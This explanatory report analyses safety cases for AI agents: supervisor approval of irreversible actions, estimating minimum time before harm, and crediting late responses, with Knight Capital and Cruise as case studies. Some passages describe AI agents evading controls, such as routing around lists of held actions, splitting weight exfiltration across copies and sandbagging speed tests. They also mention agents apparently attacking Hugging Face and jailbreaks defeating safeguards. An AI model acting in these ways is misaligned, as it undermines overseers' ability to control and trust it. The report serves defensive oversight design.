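| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Change in success rate on failing runs | Successful runs with an intervention |
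|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened on nearly every failing run but often didn't rescue it. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or look up an order. The agent could then make the same mistake later, when the supervisor had already used its one intervention. Allowing only one intervention makes the test harder than ordinary approval, where a real reviewer could step in again or refuse the action.

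GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, instead of 30.6, when the model was shown the whole run afterwards and told that the run had failed. The other three models that Canale and Soulis tested in both ways showed no clear difference. Developers should therefore be careful about choosing a supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

Unnecessary interventions did no measurable harm. On the successful runs, they changed the success rate by only 0 to 0.8 points, mostly because the agent still finished the task after the supervisor issued a refund or email in place of the agent's own. But the five supervisors made only 17 such interventions in total, too few to rule out an occasional serious mistake. A possible example comes from a separate part of the study, in which models corrected failed runs afterwards. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26,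 and the agent then failed all five times, though it had succeeded three times out of five with the original refund.

The results may not apply to an agent that hides what it is doing, because these agents made only honest mistakes. The supervisors were AI models in a simulation, so the test doesn't show how accurately or quickly a person would decide.

### The costs of approval

Holding actions can make an agent very slow. Runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 17 points where the supervisor had to decide. If a person took 30 minutes to answer each time, as in the earlier example of a reviewer with 10 alerts an hour, a run would spend 8.5 hours waiting. A company with 100 such runs a day would need 1,700 decisions a day, or about 28 hours of work at one minute each.

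An AI supervisor could approve most actions and refer only the suspicious ones to a person. In *ReplayRCA*, the supervisors would have interrupted about 14% of the successful runs, so most of those runs would finish without waiting for a person. The person would see only what the supervisor flagged, so the safety case would have to account for the supervisor's misses as well as the person's.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that frequent requests also make approval routine, and the agent's explanation can make this worse. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer who reads the agent's reasons alongside its code may check whether the code fits those reasons instead of judging it independently. A developer could test for this by comparing how many harmful actions reviewers catch with and without the agent's explanation.

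The developer also has to know which actions are irreversible. This was easy in *ReplayRCA*, because the agents had at most 17 tools and the designers had marked the irreversible ones, but an agent that uses an ordinary computer can do almost anything with a mouse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A rule that holds every "delete" command but lets all clicks through would miss that click.

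Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If a company keeps its backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted file only within that period. Small changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent might first shorten the backup period to one day, which someone could easily undo, and delete the file a week later. A reviewer who sees only the deletion may assume that the backup still exists.

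Suppose the list of irreversible actions omits 5% of the harmful actions an agent might take. An agent that makes mistakes at random will rarely take one of the omitted actions, but an agent looking for a way around the controls may choose them every time, in which case the safety case should give the hold no credit.

The situation may also change between the approval and the action. Chen and colleagues note that even after a short delay, an agent's click can be wrong for the new situation. If a reviewer approves a payment at 10:00 and the agent makes it at 10:40, someone may have altered the recipient's details in between. The system should therefore check whether anything relevant has changed before it acts and, if so, ask for approval again.

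### Estimating a minimum time for each kind of harm

Holding every action would be impractical, and many harms are slow enough that it isn't necessary. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, more than 30 hours passed between the alert and the breach of Hugging Face. A developer might reasonably argue that some harms always take hours or days, and that its staff can respond within that time.

Estimating the time before harm works best when something limits how fast the harm can build up. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the company limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second. Copying them out would take at least 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. This calculation is much like the one for the heated vessel, with bandwidth in place of the heating rate. The table compares invented examples against a total response time of 90 minutes, roughly the sum of OpenAI's stated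 times.

| Harm | What limits its speed | Minimum time | Can a 90-minute response prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out 1 terabyte of model weights | 10 megabytes a second for all traffic | 28 hours | Yes |
| Losing $100,000 | Spending limit of $20,000 an hour | 5 hours | Yes |
| Emailing a customer list to a stranger | Nothing | Seconds | No, so the email has to wait for approval |
| Weakening a security check through many small changes | Review of each change | Perhaps months | Only if someone notices the pattern |

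The limits have to apply to all copies of the agent together. If each of 100 copies had its own limit of 10 megabytes a second, they could split the weights between them and copy them out in about 17 minutes. The agent might also compress the weights or find a connection that the limit doesn't cover, so the 28-hour estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about the size of the weights and the routes out.

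A long minimum time isn't enough if nobody notices the harm building up. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company's controls could weaken over weeks and months, as staff add exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change may be reasonable and none triggers an alert, so the company would have plenty of time to respond but no particular moment at which to start.

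Past incidents give weaker support for a minimum time than limits do. The agents in July took 30 hours, but another agent might take a more direct route. If each new generation of agents took half as long as the last, the same attack would take less than an hour after five generations. Running more copies would also speed up any work they can share. Suppose the agents spent 24 of the 30 hours searching for weaknesses and the other 6 on steps that have to follow one another. With 100 times as many agents, the search could take about 15 minutes, but the whole attack would still take more than 6 hours. A developer that wants to use the attack's length as evidence should therefore look for the steps that can't happen in parallel.

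### What evidence would support a minimum time?

The developer first has to define the harm and the last moment when a response can prevent it. This can require judgement, as it does when car engineers decide when a hazardous event begins. For the theft of model weights, that moment might be when a usable part of the file has left the company, which could be well before the whole file has.

Next, the developer needs a list of the ways the agent could cause that harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers make their own list before they see the developer's, so that they don't adopt the developer's assumptions. If the reviewers find a route that takes 10 minutes and the developer's fastest takes 10 hours, the developer has to use 10 minutes in the safety case or block the route.

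The developer should then test the limits by having a team try to cause the harm as quickly as possible in a safe copy of the system. The team should use the newest model, with all its tools and as many copies as the company would run. The developer should use the shortest time the team achieves, because an agent trying to cause harm can choose the fastest route. A percentile would be misleading here, although it is suitable for human response times.

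An agent may be able to cause harm faster than even the shortest time measured in the tests. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind didn't rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that sandbagged in a speed test would make the minimum time look longer than it is. Human experts could attempt the same harm as a check, but they might be slower than the model. If the agent can't change them, limits on bandwidth or spending are better evidence because they don't depend on how hard the model tries.

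A new model, a new tool, more copies of the agent or a higher spending limit could each make the estimate wrong, so the developer should test again after any of these changes before running the agent under the old safety case. If the developer can't justify a minimum time before a particular harm, it should hold the actions that could cause that harm or remove the access that makes them possible.

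## Can a response that arrives after harm has begun count?

A response that comes too late to prevent harm can still earn credit for limiting it, as long as the safety case also counts the harm that happens first. This credit can be large when harm builds up steadily, as Knight Capital's losses did, at about $10 million a minute. A late response can't limit harm that a single action causes all at once, and some late responses add to the harm.

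### Prevention, mitigation and learning

A company might claim that a response prevents a harmful event, limits its consequences or makes a repeat less likely. Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of an event by the harm it does. Prevention reduces the frequency, and mitigation reduces the harm per event. Learning from an event also reduces the frequency, but only of later events.

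Suppose an AI agent would wipe 1,000 customer records four times a year if nobody intervened.

| Response | Wipes per year | Records lost each time | Records lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| A reviewer blocks three wipes out of four | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff restore 750 records after each wipe | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| The company fixes the fault after the first wipe | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

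Each response saves 3,000 records in the first year, but they support different claims. A safety case can cite the reviewer, but not the staff who restore records, to support a claim that the agent will rarely wipe them. The fix supports a claim about what happens after the first wipe. It doesn't help the 1,000 customers who have already lost their records, and if the first event is catastrophic, there may be no later ones to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the discovery could do more to prevent another attack than to limit that one.

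One response can support more than one claim in a safety case. Carlucci and colleagues want a company to repair the harm and change the design after oversight fails. The safety case should credit the repair as mitigation and the design change as prevention of a repeat.

### Mitigation in an event tree

HSE accepts that an operator who answers an alarm can reduce the risk of a major accident by preventing it or mitigating it. Layer of protection analysis counts both kinds of safeguard, but when a mitigating safeguard works, a smaller accident still happens, which the analyst has to assess separately.

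An event tree shows how. It starts with one event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. In this example, the heated vessel bursts once in 10,000 years, and the burst always starts a fire. The fire suppression system works nine times out of ten, and staff evacuate in time eight times out of ten. The death tolls are also invented.

| Fire suppression | Evacuation | Frequency per year | Deaths |
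|---|---|---|---|
| Works | In time | 0.000072 | 0 |
| Works | Too late | 0.000018 | 1 |
| Fails | In time | 0.000008 | 1 |
| Fails | Too late | 0.000002 | 10 |

The four frequencies add up to 0.0001, so the vessel bursts as often as before. If every burst killed ten people, the plant could expect 0.001 deaths a year. With both safeguards, it can expect 0.000046, about 22 times fewer. The plant may claim this reduction in deaths, but not a reduction in bursts.

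The smaller accidents can decide whether the plant is acceptable. Suppose the company tolerates an accident with ten deaths at most once in 200,000 years and an accident with one death at most once in 50,000 years. The worst outcome happens once in 500,000 years, which meets its target. The two outcomes with one death together happen about once in 38,000 years, which is too often. An analyst who left the burst out of the analysis because the plant has fire suppression would miss this.

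Mitigation has its own deadline. If the fire reaches the control building 10 minutes after the burst and staff need 6 minutes to leave, they have a margin of 4 minutes, even though it is too late to save the vessel. If ordering the evacuation takes 5 minutes, the fire arrives before everyone is out. The mitigating safeguards must also be independent of the accident and its causes. An explosion can break the water main that supplies the fire suppression, and the supervisor who ignored the first alarm may be the person who has to order the evacuation. ONR is similarly cautious about claims that operators will limit the damage in a severe nuclear accident.

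### Harm that accumulates and harm done at once

The amount of harm a late response can prevent depends on how the harm builds up. A simple estimate is

harm = immediate harm + rate × time until stopped.

The time until harm is stopped includes the detection delay and the response delay, and a late response can reduce only the response delay. If a pipe leaks 10 kilograms of solvent a minute, closing the valve after 20 minutes instead of 60 keeps 400 kilograms from leaking. But stopping an agent a minute after it emails a confidential file to a stranger doesn't recover the file.

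Many events cause both immediate harm and harm that accumulates. When a stranger receives a customer list, the disclosure is immediate, but fraud against those customers may continue for months, and the company can reduce it by warning them quickly. Accumulating harm can also finish before anyone responds. An agent that deletes 10,000 files at 100 a second finishes in 100 seconds, so a response after two minutes earns no more credit than one after two days, unless there is a backup.

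When harm builds up at a constant rate, the average response time matters more than the slowest responses. The two teams described earlier both average 8 minutes. The first always takes 8 minutes, while the second takes 4 minutes four times out of five and 24 the fifth time. With a 13-minute deadline, the second team fails one time in five. If there is no deadline and the harm costs $1,000 a minute, both teams lose $8,000 on average.

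This changes if the harm speeds up. Suppose a computer worm doubles the number of infected machines every 4 minutes. The steady team stops the worm when infections have grown fourfold. The other team usually stops it when they have doubled, but one time in five they have grown 64-fold, so its average is 14.4-fold growth. A safety case that claims credit for mitigation should therefore include the distribution of response times and how the rate of harm changes.

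### Knight Capital

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of faulty trading, and the loss built up at a nearly constant rate. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the trouble began when a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old program that no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded. On the morning of 1 August 2012, this program kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders, turning 212 orders into more than 4 million trades.

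Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and bet about $3.15 billion against others. The $10 million a minute figure is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close these positions.

If the loss had grown at a constant rate, stopping after 5 minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved $409 million. That response would have been very valuable, though too late to prevent a serious loss. The saving might have been greater, because Knight's trades were moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

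Knight did have a chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with the old program. The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to read one and find the faulty server. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed the positions building up when the market opened, so the detection delay was short. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits on each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for responding to a major incident, and its technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading.

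In one attempt to stop the loss, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem" because the old program was on those servers too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the faulty program could have gone from receiving one in eight orders to receiving all of them. A safety case that assumed the harm would continue at its original rate until someone stopped it would have underestimated the loss.

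### Alert limits and rate caps

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires algorithmic trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Companion rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, state that alerts must come this quickly to be effective.

At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000. The regulation requires the people who receive the alert to take remedial action "as soon as possible", but gives them no fixed time limit. If they took 10 minutes, the loss would grow by $102 million, and the five-second limit would cover less than 1% of the total delay.

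The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This function can't undo completed trades, and Knight had completed more than 4 million. The regulation allows alerts about possible market manipulation to come as late as the next trading day. That is much too slow to limit a loss like Knight's, but it may still help a firm catch a manipulator before the next attempt.

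Another requirement depends less on people reacting quickly. After an algorithm has repeated a trade a set number of times, the trading system has to switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Knight's system was making about 1,500 trades a second, so a limit of 1,000 repeats could have stopped it in under a second. If staff had then been slow to respond, Knight would have lost only trading time.

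A cap on the trading rate helps even if it doesn't stop the system. The table assumes that the loss is proportional to the rate and the time.

| Trading stops after | Loss at the actual rate | Loss with a cap at a tenth of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.85 million | $0.085 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $1 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $5 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $46 million |

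With the rate cap, people who took 45 minutes to respond would have lost slightly less than people who took 5 minutes without it. But a rate cap lets the harm keep growing until someone responds, while a cap on the total limits how large it can get.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that would block new orders. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Knight lost about 7 cents for each dollar of its positions, so stopping at $2 million would probably have limited the loss to roughly $140,000.

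A cap low enough to stop a fault quickly may also block legitimate trading on a busy day. The SEC pointed to a more selective control, which compares the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight's system was making about 19,000 trades for each customer order, and an automatic check could have caught that mismatch without slowing normal business.

### A safety case that allows a month

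Trading losses can grow by millions of dollars in a minute, but some misuse of AI takes weeks or months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows a developer a month to respond. The paper describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, where novices are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and bans suspicious users.

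These safeguards may fail after release, for example if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards. The developer's response would come after this failure, and possibly after some people had begun to misuse the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues calculate the annual risk as

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, with *p*(*t*) the chance for someone who spends time *t* on the attempt and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and has to keep the difference below a threshold.

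Safeguards reduce the risk by making each attempt take longer. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 harmful requests and could get them in 10 days from an assistant without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice needs 30 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then. The developer estimates the extra time by paying a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measuring how long it takes.

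The red team keeps working after release and also looks for jailbreaks on the internet and the black market. If the developer sees that the risk will cross the threshold, it has a month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The safety case credits this response with keeping the expected harm below the threshold, even if some attempts succeed.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to carry out their attempts. A developer that needs the full month to respond therefore has two months to notice the jailbreak. If the jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the red team finds it, the developer has only about three weeks left to respond.

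The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. But a widely known jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If it tripled the number of new attempts, it would triple the risk from them, and risk could reach the threshold much sooner.

Restricting access can't take back answers that people already have, so someone who has finished asking questions can continue the attempt without the assistant. The developer in the example also updates its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. This helps against later users but doesn't stop anyone who already has the answers.

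The paper gives two starting points for the month. In the outline, the month starts when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold. In the full safety case, it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold, which would allow the risk to be too high for a month. The first version fits the rest of the argument better, because the developer is also supposed to show that the risk forecast for a month ahead is below the threshold.

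Whichever version applies, the safety case's only evidence that the developer can respond within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. The month is as poorly supported as the 11.3 minutes that the owner of Salem Unit 2 assumed for its operators. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in and suggest that developers practise their response before release. A developer that adopted the argument would need results from such drills, including how long managers took to agree to restrict a profitable product.

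Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain settings, and that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats to future work. Better assistants could make this problem more common by shortening the time a novice needs to cause such harm.

Society can also reduce the harm from attempts that succeed, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to damage. In the formula, this can lower *D*, the damage per success, without changing the number of attempts. Other organisations would have to provide most of this protection, so a developer that wanted credit for it would need evidence that it was in place.

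### Rollback and EU law

Late responses deserve less credit when nobody can undo what an AI agent has done. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that two common remedies may not work for agents. A kill switch that shuts the system down after a triggering event requires someone to predict the event, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

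Even occasional failures can greatly reduce the credit a rollback deserves. Suppose an agent corrupts a database that would cost $1 million to rebuild, and a successful restore from backup cuts the loss to $50,000, a twentyfold reduction. If the backup fails one time in ten, the average loss is 0.1 × $1 million + 0.9 × $50,000 = $145,000, a reduction of only about sevenfold. A safety case should therefore rely on tests in which staff restore the whole system, including reversing the changes the agent made in other companies' systems. Those changes can be harder to undo because, for example, a supplier can refuse to cancel an order the agent placed by mistake.

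Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes both remedies part of human oversight. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override or reverse its output and to halt it "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems for oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it doesn't clearly require the companies using those systems to put the oversight measures into practice. The presence of a stop button is therefore weak evidence that someone will be ready to use it.

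*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that, under Article 14, reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is insufficient if the irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, the system needs ways to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation before the action or, where technically feasible, an undo function. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails to outsiders, making payments, changing a live database and releasing code.

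This conclusion still allows a company to review an action afterwards if it finds in its risk assessment that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument applies only to agents that count as high-risk, for example because they screen job applicants. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Nannini and colleagues are interpreting the law, and they note that as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

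Their proposal would also reduce the time lost to waiting for approval. While one action waits for a person, the agent can carry on with any work that doesn't depend on it. An agent that needs approval for a refund could still prepare the weekly sales report, but it shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way. Once the person decides, the system should check the dependent actions again before carrying them out. With shorter delays, a company has less reason to replace approval with a review after the fact.

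Late review can also shift blame without reducing harm. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", responsible for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. A person who first sees a payment the day after an agent makes it is in this position. Their review may help the company correct the next payment, but a safety case shouldn't credit it with protecting the one already made.

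### The Cruise crash

A response after an accident can also injure someone further. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to the US Department of Justice, the robotaxi didn't detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with injuries.

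Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Cruise says the car mistook the frontal collision for a side impact.

These errors mattered because the car's response depended on what had happened. Cruise explained in its recall notice, filed with the American road safety regulator NHTSA, that the software based the response on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car then pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

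Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a lane can cause a second crash. But a safety case has to subtract the harm that the response causes. Suppose that in 1,000 collisions, pulling over prevents 20 second crashes but drags 5 people trapped under the car, and that dragging someone is five times as harmful as a second crash. Pulling over then prevents 20 second crashes but causes as much harm as 25. If the car could detect nine out of ten trapped people and stay still, that harm would fall to the equivalent of 2.5 second crashes, and pulling over would be worthwhile.

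The car had already stopped, so it could have stayed still until a person checked underneath it. That would have blocked the lane for longer and risked a second crash, but it wouldn't have depended on identifying the type of collision. Knight's staff faced a similar choice. Removing the new code could help only if they had diagnosed the fault correctly, whereas disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the unwanted trades whatever the cause. A late response is easier to credit if it works without a correct diagnosis, because people have the least time to make one when harm is already under way.
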